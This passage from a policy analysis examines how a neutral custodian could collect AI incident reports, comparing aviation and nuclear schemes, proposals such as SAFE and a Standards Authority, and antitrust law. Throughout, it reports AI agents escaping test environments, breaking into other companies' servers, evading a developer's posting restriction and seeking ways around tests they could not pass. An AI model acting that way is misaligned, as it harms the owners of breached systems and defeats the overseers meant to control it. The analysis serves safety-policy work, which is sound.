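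ASIAS had access to the tracking data but was not actively monitoring it. PSA Airlines, which operated the airliner, belonged to ASIAS but could not see that data, and the army did not take part. An FAA system flagged 874 potentially risky events around the airport in about three years, and FAA reviewers classed none of them as a near collision. Tower staff had identified the spot where the aircraft later collided as dangerous, but their proposals to change the helicopter routes met resistance within the FAA. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* attributes the collision to insufficient analysis and slow corrective action rather than a lack of data.

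Homendy also found that helicopter operators were mostly unaware that they were repeatedly setting off collision alarms in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. A custodian must be able to contact the company that can fix a problem, even if it withholds information from everyone else. The FAA also needed someone with the authority and willingness to act on the information it already had.

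The results from PARTS are much more precise. Its January 2025 study matched carmakers' data with police reports, and about 2.1 million of the vehicles in the crash records were relevant to the analysis. The study found that automatic emergency braking roughly halves rear-end crashes, and that systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by 9%. These figures measure the effect of the braking systems, not of PARTS, and carmakers might have installed the systems anyway. PARTS contributed the knowledge of how well the systems work, which would have been hard to get without carmakers' records because police reports don't have to list a car's safety equipment.

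ORX gives banks data about large losses they have not suffered themselves, which should improve their estimates, but this doesn't show that members lose less money. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer at American nuclear plants in the decades after Three Mile Island, and INPO's inspections probably helped. But the accident also led the federal regulator to tighten its rules, and operators had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns because an idle plant earns nothing, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

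There is good evidence that custodians produce useful knowledge and fair evidence that companies sometimes act on it, but nobody has measured how many accidents custodians prevent. A sound test would need a similar industry without a custodian, and none exists for American aviation or nuclear power.

### Guessing which developer wrote a report

De-identification works well for ASRS because a report about a garbled instruction could have come from any of a great many pilots. ASIAS had 45 commercial airlines in 2020, so a blind guess at which one a lesson came from would be right about 2% of the time. With five AI developers, a blind guess would be right 20% of the time, and a rival developer's guess would be right 25% of the time because it can rule itself out.

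Each detail in a report weakens anonymity more when the pool of companies is small. If a report mentions a feature that one company in five has, nine of the 45 airlines fit but only one of the five developers does. If two developers share the feature, a guess between them is right half the time. If the report also gives a date, and one of the two had an unexplained outage that day, readers may be able to tell which developer the report is about.

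The starting figure of 20% is too low if some developers have more incidents than others. Suppose A has ten incidents and the other four developers have one each. Anyone who attributes every report to A without reading them will be right ten times out of fourteen, or 71% of the time. This also harms A, since people will blame it for the other four reports too.

There are several ways to make guessing harder, and each takes something useful out of the report.

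The custodian could wait a year before publishing a report and give only the year of the event. By then, more developers may have had similar incidents, and readers would find it harder to match a report to a particular outage. Delay does little harm in aviation if aircraft and runways change slowly, but AI developers replace their models every few months and might read about a fault in a system that nobody uses any more. The more serious problem is that other developers may repeat the incident in the meantime, so it is reasonable to delay the full account but not a warning about the fault.

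The custodian could publish only totals, such as "three of five developers had agents escape from a test environment". Even totals can expose a developer when there are so few, so the custodian might publish a category only if at least three developers had reported something in it. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 20% chance per year of a certain kind of failure. The chance that at least one has it in a given year is 67%, but the chance that at least three do is only about 6%, so the rule would suppress more than nine in ten of the warnings. With 45 airlines and the same 20% chance, at least three would have the failure in 99.7% of years, so the rule would suppress almost no warnings.

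Totals, including those from secure computation, also leave out what went wrong. PARTS can rely on them because it is studying a statistical question, such as whether cars with a certain brake crash less often, and has data on millions of vehicles. AI developers mostly need to know how a single unusual incident happened.

**Control failures without the story.** The custodian could leave out the events and describe only which safeguard failed and how to fix it. For the Hugging Face breach, an invented report of this kind might read:

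A developer monitored models' written reasoning, but not during its security tests. When another tool raised an alert, on-call staff let the test continue. Staff who later handled a related problem did not know about the earlier signs. Developers should extend monitoring to all security tests, give on-call staff clear rules for stopping one, and keep a shared record of alerts.

The short version keeps a surprising amount of the practical value. Another developer could act on all three recommendations within a week without learning which company was involved. But readers have to trust the custodian's view of the cause. In its full analysis, OpenAI found that its agents had mostly discussed tasks no model had solved, which suggests that agents may look for ways around a test when they can't pass it. If the custodian had missed that pattern, readers of the short version couldn't have found it.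 Engineers also can't reproduce an escape if they are told only that it occurred.

The custodian should consider how much each detail narrows the list of suspects and how much it helps the reader. For example, naming Irregular in a report about one of its test environments would have narrowed the list only from five suspects to Irregular's four known clients, and the other three clients would have known exactly where to look. By contrast, the size of an unreleased model may identify the developer at once and gives a rival little to act on.

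The custodian could also accept reports from deployers, the companies that build products on developers' models or use the models in their own work. If 45 deployers joined the five developers, a blind guess at which company filed a report would be right only 2% of the time. But adding deployers wouldn't help hide the source of reports about training incidents, which developers most want to hide. Only companies that train models can have these incidents, so the report must have come from one of the five developers.

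The most useful fact in a deployer's report is often which model was involved, but that fact identifies the developer even if the deployer stays anonymous. If the custodian removes it, other users of the model won't know that they are at risk. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) handles the equivalent problem by telling the responsible organisation directly. An AI custodian could likewise send the model's name to its developer and a general warning to everyone else, but the model's other users would then have to rely on the developer to warn them, and the developer may prefer to keep quiet.

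There is still a good case for including deployers, because they see things developers don't. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) describe how the FAA learns about aircraft collisions with birds and other animals. One study estimated that the agency's systems received reports of 91% of these collisions. Air traffic employees supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% from other sources. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of worker, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has separate systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. An AI custodian might need different forms for developers, testing contractors and deployers, and someone to spot forms that describe the same event.

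INPO, by contrast, does not keep plants anonymous within the group. Members can learn which plant had a problem, and chief executives hear how their peers' plants scored, but the public learns neither. This keeps the technical detail and adds some peer pressure, which anonymous ratings could not do. INPO's approach seems to suit five developers better than ASRS's, since rivals would often work out who wrote an anonymous report.

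Nuclear operators have had less to fear from one another than AI developers do. Most have traditionally sold electricity in their own regions, and an accident at any plant can turn the public against all of them. AI developers compete for the same customers, so one could gain by leaking a rival's report to a journalist. The custodian can discourage this by giving each member a copy with slightly different wording and recording who received which. If a leaked passage is published word for word, the custodian can identify the leaker from the wording, though a member that paraphrases the report could still avoid detection.

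## Proposals for a neutral body to hold AI incident reports

AI developers have no custodian like INPO or ASRS, but several groups have proposed one, and most of them promise that it would be neutral. The word alone settles very little. Five narrower questions are easier to answer:

- Who pays for the body? If five developers each cover a fifth of its budget, any of them can threaten a fifth of its jobs by leaving.
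- Who governs it? The board decides what counts as an incident and which patterns the staff investigate.
- Who may read the raw reports, meaning the reports as developers wrote them, with names and technical details?
- Can a member block a finding it dislikes?
- Does the body also sell to its members, regulate them or compete with them?

A body can do badly on some of these criteria and still work. INPO's members fund it. The FAA funds ASRS, but pilots still file reports because NASA withholds most of the raw reports from the FAA. Developers who fear rivals and prosecutors would similarly care most about who reads the raw reports, while outsiders who fear a cover-up would care more about who can block a finding.

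### Collecting reports under non-disclosure agreements

Brundage, Avin and colleagues made an early proposal in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). A trusted third party would sign a non-disclosure agreement with each developer, collect its private incident reports and remove anything that identified the developer. An organisation would then run an online database of the anonymised reports, using encryption and passwords to protect incidents that were not public. Researchers would search the database for patterns.

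One organisation could collect the reports and another could run the database. The database's staff would then never have to see a developer's name, so a leak from the database would do less damage. This answers the question about raw reports well, but the proposal is much weaker on the other questions, because it calls for a neutral party without settling who would pay for it or appoint its managers.

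Each developer's agreement with the third party would determine whether the developer could block a finding. Requiring the developer's approval before release would let it veto findings about its own incidents, but letting the third party decide what to release would give the developer a reason to share less.

The agreements are also separate, so developer A can't learn from its own whether developer B has signed one or reported anything. Brundage and colleagues recommended that developers publicise their commitment to sharing incidents and their procedures for doing so. A would then have some idea of what B had promised, but would still have to take B's word that it had kept the promise.

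### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's members went further in March 2025, when they signed an agreement to share information with one another. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, it covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security. One example is a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards.
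- Threats, meaning people or methods that might give someone unauthorised access to a model or let them manipulate it.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The Hugging Face breach fits only partly into this scheme's three categories. The threat category covers threats to a model, but in July the model was the attacker. OpenAI could have told the other members that its agents were able to break into a company's servers, since that is a capability of concern. It could also have reported the weaknesses in its test environment under a generous reading of the first category. But one of the more useful lessons, that on-call staff saw an alert and let the test continue, doesn't fit comfortably in any of the three.

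Judged by the five questions, the Forum looks like a members' organisation, because the companies that share the information also fund it and sit on its board. In its favour, it sells no models and regulates nobody, but its members are competitors who receive each other's information. The members have not published their agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether contributions carry the contributor's name, whether a member can block a warning, or whether sharing is compulsory.

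OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belong to the Forum, and no other design discussed here has comparable membership. The Forum also plans to refine its information-sharing over time. Adding incidents and near misses as a fourth category of shared information would be easier than persuading the same four companies to join a new body, but the information would still not reach the public.

### Two schemes built for cyberattacks

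MITRE, which already pools data for airlines and carmakers, launched an AI incident-sharing scheme in October 2024. Anyone can submit an incident through a website, and MITRE passes an anonymised version to a group of trusted organisations. When an organisation submits incidents, MITRE considers it for membership of the group, which is a mild reciprocity rule. The launch partners included Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. Most of the partners use or protect AI systems, and few train frontier models.

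MITRE answers the neutrality questions better than most. It is a non-profit that sells no AI models, and its own staff handle the raw reports. Most of its money comes from American government contracts, which might worry a developer that expects a federal investigation. The larger problem is that the scheme suits cases in which a person has tricked or tampered with a model, and is less suited to those in which an agent escapes from a test without anyone's help. It grew out of ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems.

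The White House proposed an AI information sharing and analysis centre in *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Banking, electric power and other industries have had such centres since around the turn of the century, so that a company under attack can warn the rest. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the AI centre, working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Cyber Director. The centre would share intelligence about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure.

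An electricity company could learn from the centre that AI agents were probing other companies' control systems. But housing the centre in Homeland Security is awkward for developers, because the department includes the Secret Service, which investigates computer crime. A developer that reported a break-in by its own model would be reporting to a possible investigator. The FAA had NASA run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to avoid this kind of problem. The centre's finances and access rules also need a lot of work.

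### What members of SAFE would have to report

The most detailed proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a response to the summer's break-ins. Nvidia, the chipmaker, set up the Open Secure AI Alliance within days of the Hugging Face disclosures. A week later, on 4 August 2026, the alliance published a draft of SAFE for comment. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) credits the draft to contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Red Hat and other members. The foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software projects, now runs the alliance.

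Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the events that a member would have to report. They include cases in which an AI system:

- accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation to do so.

Members would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, they would have to report an incident even if the model believed its surroundings were simulated, which was the most common excuse over the summer. Unauthorised access would be enough to require a report, so Google could not have relied on its argument that the break-ins in May did no harm.

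The German wiki, DSEwiki, is a harder case because it let anybody edit its pages, so OpenAI could argue that its agents needed no authorisation from the site. The agents had evaded OpenAI's own restriction on posting, which makes the episode an incident as defined here, but SAFE's list concentrates on harm to other people's systems and data. An agent that evades its developer's controls without affecting anyone else's systems or data would have to qualify as a near miss.

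Members must also preserve the evidence: the prompts, a trace of what the agent did, the software tools it called, and its permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that SAFE was modelled on ASRS and compared the "harness", the software through which a model acts, to an aircraft's flight recorder. (ASIAS, which uses flight-recorder data, is a closer match.)

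A developer may need these records to understand its own incident. In a comment at CircleID, Justin Philip Flores describes how a firewall caught ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, escaping during training. The team assumed it had an ordinary security problem. It identified its own agent only after matching the firewall's timestamps with the training records, and then mentioned the episode as an anecdote in a much longer paper. But collecting such detailed evidence is dangerous, because a file of working credentials from several companies would attract thieves. Members would therefore need to cancel passwords and keys before sending anything.

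### SAFE's deadlines

The timetable below combines Axios' account with the one in Cybersecurity Dive.

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
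| 90 days | Provides an update on the repairs |

If the deadlines ran from when a developer learned of its incident, they would have made little difference to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, or to Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed its role a day after establishing it. Anthropic found its three break-ins on Friday 24 July and published them on Thursday 30 July, the day its confidential report would have been due. Google, which said nothing until 18 September, would have had to report to SAFE in the first week of August and to the public around the end of August.

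However, the 30-day deadline has a large exception. It is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Security is a good reason to wait if the victim's systems are still open to attack. But a developer that has been subpoenaed can plausibly claim a legal constraint for years, and people most want to read about the incidents that lead to subpoenas.

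If a developer doesn't use the exception, its confidential report protects it for less than a month. ASRS never asks pilots to publish anything, but SAFE would ask a developer to report an incident privately and then disclose it publicly, which seems to give up much of the benefit of a confidential channel. The arrangement makes more sense for near misses, if those stay confidential, because nobody outside the company would otherwise hear of them.

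Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable reports. He told Infosecurity Magazine (*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*) that the usual systems for reporting software flaws don't suit AI agents. A company can patch a flaw in ordinary software, and the flaw gets a number that everyone can look up. An agent that uses access it shouldn't have had may leave nothing to patch or number, and it may not behave the same way next time. Other companies would need a description of the behaviour, which they could get through SAFE.

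### Who would run SAFE, and who has joined

The Open Secure AI Alliance itself would receive the reports, analyse them and notify the parties concerned, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The Linux Foundation wants independent governance that represents the full range of interested parties, with no single vendor or industry segment controlling the findings. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". These principles are reasonable, but they don't specify who would appoint the governing body, how it would vote or who would pay for it.

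Access to the raw reports matters even more in SAFE than in the Forum. Cisco and CrowdStrike sell security products, and a file showing how an agent got into a company would help them design better ones. Nvidia sells chips to the developers SAFE wants reports from, and also releases its own models. Boitano wants cybersecurity experts to examine the flight recorders. If those experts work for member companies, a developer would be giving its logs to its suppliers and sometimes to its competitors. SAFE could avoid this by employing its own analysts and, like NASA, barring them from working for the companies that report.

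SAFE does not appear to penalize members that report late or leave something out. The Linux Foundation describes it as a way of learning, without a focus on blame or enforcement. The alliance could presumably expel a member, but expulsion would only release the member from the duty it had broken. SAFE also doesn't appear to have an auditor, so the other members could not check on a member that stayed silent.

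The more immediate difficulty is that the companies with the best-known incidents haven't joined the alliance. On 9 October 2026, Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* reported that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not members, though it had more than 100 members. These include Microsoft, Adobe, Dell and the French developer Mistral. The alliance grew out of an open letter that asked the White House to support open-source AI. OpenAI and Google had reportedly signed the letter.

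Asked why OpenAI was missing, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, said that several big companies had not signed and that hundreds of others were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. He didn't say whether OpenAI was one of them. The alliance's cause may partly explain OpenAI's absence. The Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, presents open models as fundamental to security, which is an odd position for OpenAI or Anthropic to endorse when their main products are closed. SAFE's rules would apply equally to open and closed systems.

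The draft was still open for comment on the same website in early September. By the time Weatherford spoke in October, the alliance had not announced a final version or a first report.

### The case against SAFE and its sponsors' replies

Gabriel Accascina, the pilot whose ASRS report appears in the previous section, supports SAFE but thinks it lacks an equivalent of NASA, which runs ASRS. His article in CircleID calls for public institutions to have a role from the start. He compares SAFE with ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses and grew out of a 1998 US government paper. He says private leadership made ICANN quick and technically competent, but it didn't gain broad international legitimacy until 2016. He argues that SAFE's categories and working habits would similarly be hard to change by the end of a pilot program.

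The sponsors reply that no single vendor will control the findings and that anyone can comment on the draft. This answers the charge of control by Nvidia much better than the charge of control by vendors as a group, since five companies can write rules that suit all five. Accascina wants international bodies to have a say only in the categories, the format of reports, the design of tests and the distribution of lessons. He doesn't want them to have a veto or see confidential reports, so the alliance could agree while giving up very little.

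The sponsors may also want SAFE to help them avoid regulation. Weatherford told Tech.eu that the White House and legislators were discussing new laws on AI and that Nvidia was "trying to get in front of this conversation". According to ETV Bharat, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called AI safety an engineering problem for companies to solve without regulation that could slow innovation. Companies can cite a voluntary reporting scheme to support that argument even if it receives few reports. This is a reason to judge SAFE by its reports. Weatherford answered the suggestion that the alliance was a symbolic gesture by pointing to the number of members, which doesn't show whether they report incidents.

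Accascina also objects that SAFE might share its lessons only with members. He would keep reports confidential and make lessons public by default, with exceptions that are narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The developer concerned could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but could not decide alone whether publication was safe. The Linux Foundation says SAFE could publish tests, detection rules, model configurations and response guides "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to SAFE.

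Accascina has the better argument about safety, because people who aren't members also build AI systems. But making the lessons public weakens the incentive to join, because OpenAI could read SAFE's guidance without contributing a report. SAFE could offer contributors something extra, as PARTS does. For example, it could test a member's safeguards against the failures in its collection.

A third objection is that SAFE offers no legal protection. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's provision that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A victim's lawyers can therefore ask for the logs a developer keeps for SAFE. SAFE offers nothing like the relief from penalties that pilots get.

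Nvidia replies that companies in cybersecurity already share information about threats and will do the same here. "There's been very little pushback", Julien Soriano, one of its security executives, told Axios. But Soriano was describing people who wanted to join, and the companies with most reason to push back have stayed away. Reporting a threat is also much easier than reporting one's own mistake, because a company that warns others about a hacker is the victim, while a developer that reported its agent had broken into a hospital would be admitting fault.

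When Flores asked what SAFE could offer, Accascina replied that it would at least be "a common system of record, rather than no system at all". That is a fair defence of starting with something imperfect, though the record would still consist mainly of what members chose to submit.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the four companies outside SAFE have been planning a body of their own. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, based on unnamed sources, that the body was provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and was targeting a launch in late 2026 or early 2027.

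The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the new body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. It would therefore write the rules on what developers must report, but it is unclear whether it would also hold the reports.

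FINRA is a much stronger institution than the Standards Authority the companies have described. American brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them and is supervised by a federal agency. Its Rule 4530 requires a broker to report certain events within 30 days of when it knew or should have known about them. The "should have known" standard removes the incentive to avoid looking for problems. The rule also doesn't depend on promises from rivals, because they have the same duty. The Standards Authority would have no government oversight at first, and its founders had not set out any enforcement powers by late September.

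The companies first wanted federal oversight. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. The lack of oversight therefore looks less like an attempt to escape regulation, though it has the same effect on neutrality.

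The authority does poorly on governance because it would help decide which models count as "frontier", and therefore which companies need assessment, while its founders compete with those companies. The working group expects to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round, but could include them later if their models became capable enough. 李 reports fears that this arrangement would become a barrier to entry. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The group had not yet contacted some of the people under consideration, so it is too early to judge the authority by who might be involved.

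The authority would also be a poor place to send candid reports, because it would hold developers to account by certifying auditors and checking whether developers keep their commitments. Wei and Heim advise keeping accountability apart from learning. The authority could set the definitions and deadlines while a separate custodian received the reports. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about AI by founding another organisation. The Forum, SAFE and the authority all claim a part in incident reporting, which lends that remark some support.

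### Singapore's pilot

On 28 October 2026, Lawrence Wong suggested that countries start by agreeing on a common set of incident categories and on what information to share, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. They would then work out how to collect and exchange reports securely, see what went wrong, and only afterwards consider a wider framework. Participation could remain voluntary, and small groups of interested countries could begin without waiting for the rest.

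Wong spoke at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. The meeting followed a joint statement in September that called for shared reporting of serious safety incidents, among other things. The leaders of the United States and China did not sign that statement, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. All the developers in the 2026 break-ins described here are American, so a pilot without US participation could ask them for reports but would have trouble requiring them.

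The pilot might do better with users, whose near misses Wong also wants to collect. A bank in Singapore has little reason to hide a near miss caused by an American company's model, and might be glad to have somewhere to report it. But users couldn't report what happens in a developer's own tests.

Most of the neutrality questions remain unanswered because Wong did not name an organisation to hold the reports, a source of funding or any participants. Most governments have no AI products to protect, but they do regulate and prosecute, so a developer would want to know whether a report it sent to Singapore could reach a regulator in Brussels. As of the end of October, the pilot was a suggestion that other countries could take up.

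### Whether one member's duty depends on another's

None of these designs is known to contain a conditional disclosure commitment. The Forum's agreement comes closest, because competing developers signed it together, but its terms are private. MITRE's mild reciprocity rule does not require anyone to contribute.

The omission probably costs SAFE the most. If Anthropic joined alone, it would owe a report within four business days of each incident, while OpenAI, Google and Meta owed nothing and could read any lessons that SAFE published. In the five-developer example, disclosure paid only once three companies took part. SAFE could remove the risk of joining alone by adding a clause like this invented one:

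A frontier developer's duty to report to SAFE begins once at least three frontier developers have joined. Until then, the developer must still preserve evidence and notify anyone affected by an incident.

Because signatures alone trigger this duty, SAFE would also need auditors, and the Standards Authority plans to certify some.

| Design | Status | When a member must share | Does the duty depend on another member? |
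|---|---|---|---|
| Third party under non-disclosure agreements | Proposed in 2020 | When its own agreement requires it | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Agreement signed in March 2025 | Terms not public | Not known |
| MITRE's scheme | Launched in October 2024 | Never, because sharing is voluntary | No |
| AI information sharing and analysis centre | Proposed in July 2025 | No duty set out | No |
| SAFE | Draft published in August 2026 | Within four business days of a reportable event | No |
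| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Rules not yet written | Not decided |
| Singapore's pilot | Suggested in October 2026 | Never, because participation is voluntary | No |

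## What the law forbids, protects and requires

If SAFE adopted a clause that started a developer's reporting duty once three developers had joined, the clause would create an agreement between competitors, and American antitrust law would apply to it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court has long held that this covers only unreasonable restraints, because a literal reading would ban many ordinary contracts.

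Courts decide what is unreasonable in two main ways. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are normally illegal "per se", meaning that the court presumes harm and doesn't consider justifications. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Section 1 covers only agreements, so it does not apply to a developer that discloses unilaterally. But if company A makes a conditional commitment to disclose once company B signs, and B then signs, a court could well find an agreement even though the two companies never signed the same document.

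### Why incident causes are safer to share than release plans

Suppose developer A tells developer B that it will hold back its next model until March. B can then relax its own schedule, and customers wait longer for both models. If A instead tells B that its monitoring did not cover security tests, B can extend its own monitoring, but it can't use that information to charge more or release later.

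The legal risk comes from details disclosed along with an incident's cause. For example, if OpenAI had privately told three rivals about the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face breach, the rivals would have learned something about its plans. The escrow template should therefore leave out release dates, prices, customers and computing budgets, and the auditor should remove any that appear.

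Sharing information through a neutral intermediary can still violate antitrust law. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes two recent appeals court rulings on software that recommends prices to competing sellers. In both cases, liability depended on whether the software pooled the sellers' non-public information. An intermediary pools non-public information too, so its best defence is that the information concerns incidents rather than prices.

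In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) writes that sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that most safety collaborations would probably be lawful under the rule of reason. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* groups incident reports with technical warnings about cyberattacks, and treats talks about release timing or the pace of development as much riskier. It quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, who said that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

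Lawyers considering agreements to slow AI development read the law more strictly. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that if a court sees an agreement as a bare limit on output, a safety motive is unlikely to save it. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, argued that this case may prevent agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all.

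The reassuring reading seems right for incident reports, because developers need a safety defence only if their pledge harms competition. Under the engineers' case, they can also still argue that public reports help competition by letting customers compare products. A private exchange doesn't give customers this information, so developers would have to argue that it leads to better products.

A pledge can still come close to the kind of agreement the law forbids. Felstead discusses a scheme in which developers share an auditor, and one developer's failed safety test obliges the others to pause similar work. He thinks this may work like a joint limit on output. The severity override in the escrow agreement avoids the problem because the auditor only gives advice, and each signatory decides for itself whether to stop any work.

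### American guidance and the 2015 cybersecurity statute

Developers have little official antitrust guidance to rely on. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. In February 2026, they asked for public comments on a replacement and listed information sharing and "conditional dealing with competitors" among the possible topics. They had not issued a replacement by the summer, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

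Restoring the old text would not be enough. Its "safety zones" protected collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of a market, or research projects with at least three independent rivals. An arrangement between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would be unlikely to meet either test.

In September, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, and the department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. Most of the experts in the Chamber's November survey opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance.

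The companies have asked for much more than permission to share incident reports. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says that they approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. That objection is much weaker against sharing incident reports, particularly if small developers can read them too. Developers would do better to ask about sharing reports separately from the slowdown.

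Developers could now send a draft pledge to the Justice Department for a business review. The department can answer that it has no present intention to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that the last possibility puts developers off. Even a favourable answer describes only the department's current intentions, and it doesn't prevent lawsuits by state attorneys general or by private plaintiffs, who can normally claim three times their losses.

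The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection against antitrust claims. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the antitrust agencies can limit damages to actual losses. The Act's definition of a venture includes collecting and exchanging research information, which could cover a pool of incident reports. But the rule-of-reason guarantee applies to people "making or performing a contract", so a signed agreement is safer than matching public promises.

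The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts some exchanges from antitrust law. The exemption covers "cyber threat indicators", such as signs of an attack or a security flaw, and measures to defend against them. The agencies had said in a 2014 policy statement that properly designed sharing of such information was unlikely to be an antitrust problem.

A drawback of the statute for AI developers is that its renewal is only temporary. It lapsed when its original term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress later revived it for a limited time. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, described the exemption as still in place in March, but a developer has to check that an extension is in force on the day it shares anything.

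The other drawback is narrow scope. The flaw that OpenAI's agents used to escape would probably count as a threat indicator, but the finding that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round limits probably would not. Other developers need to know about both equally. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would close this gap by exempting exchanges about any "frontier model risk" made to prevent, investigate or reduce it.

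### Penalties and boycotts

A modest payment for reporting late shouldn't change the analysis much, because it only enforces a duty that is probably lawful. But barring the late developer from releasing a model for a month would limit output.

Punishing developers that refuse to sign is legally riskier. Suppose the signatories agreed not to use any testing contractor that also worked for Meta until Meta joined. This might push Meta to join, since few contractors can run such tests, but it would be a group boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone.

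The Supreme Court has condemned boycotts even when their aims were sympathetic. In 1990, it ruled against lawyers in Washington who had refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised the lawyers' very low fees. An older case more closely resembles a disclosure pledge with an auditor. In the 1930s, a guild of dress designers tried to stop shops from selling copies of its members' designs. It inspected shops, held hearings, fined its own members and refused to supply shops that sold copies. The Court found in 1941 that the guild was acting as a private government, and that the wrong of copying didn't justify the boycott.

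A reciprocity rule also excludes outsiders, but more mildly, because they lose only the reports. In a 1985 case about a purchasing cooperative that had expelled a member, the Court said such exclusions are automatically illegal only if the group has market power or controls something rivals need to compete. The four developers may well have market power, and their reports become harder to do without as more companies join.

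To reduce the risk, the annex to the model clause should be open to any developer that meets published criteria, rather than limited to a fixed list. Mayer Brown's *Proceed With Caution* (2026), written for chemical and metals companies, advises that participation in industry transparency schemes should remain "voluntary in reality". A developer should be free to stay out, and signatories should not tell its suppliers that it has done so.

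### What a private contract can protect

Even if an agreement is lawful, a victim's lawyers may seek the documents it produces. In a private contract, the custodian can promise to keep a report confidential, warn the developer if anyone demands it and ask a judge to limit its use. But the custodian can't promise to refuse a valid subpoena, because two companies can't agree to withhold evidence from a court. The Alabama attorney general, who subpoenaed OpenAI in August, could have sent a similar demand to a custodian.

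Encryption doesn't prevent disclosure in a lawsuit. The escrow agent can't open the files it holds, but the auditor has the keys and the developer has its own copies. Each side in a lawsuit normally has to hand over relevant documents that it controls, even if it has also deposited them elsewhere. Once a developer expects a lawsuit, it also has to preserve the evidence, so the auditor and the agent would need to suspend the routine destruction of keys and files.

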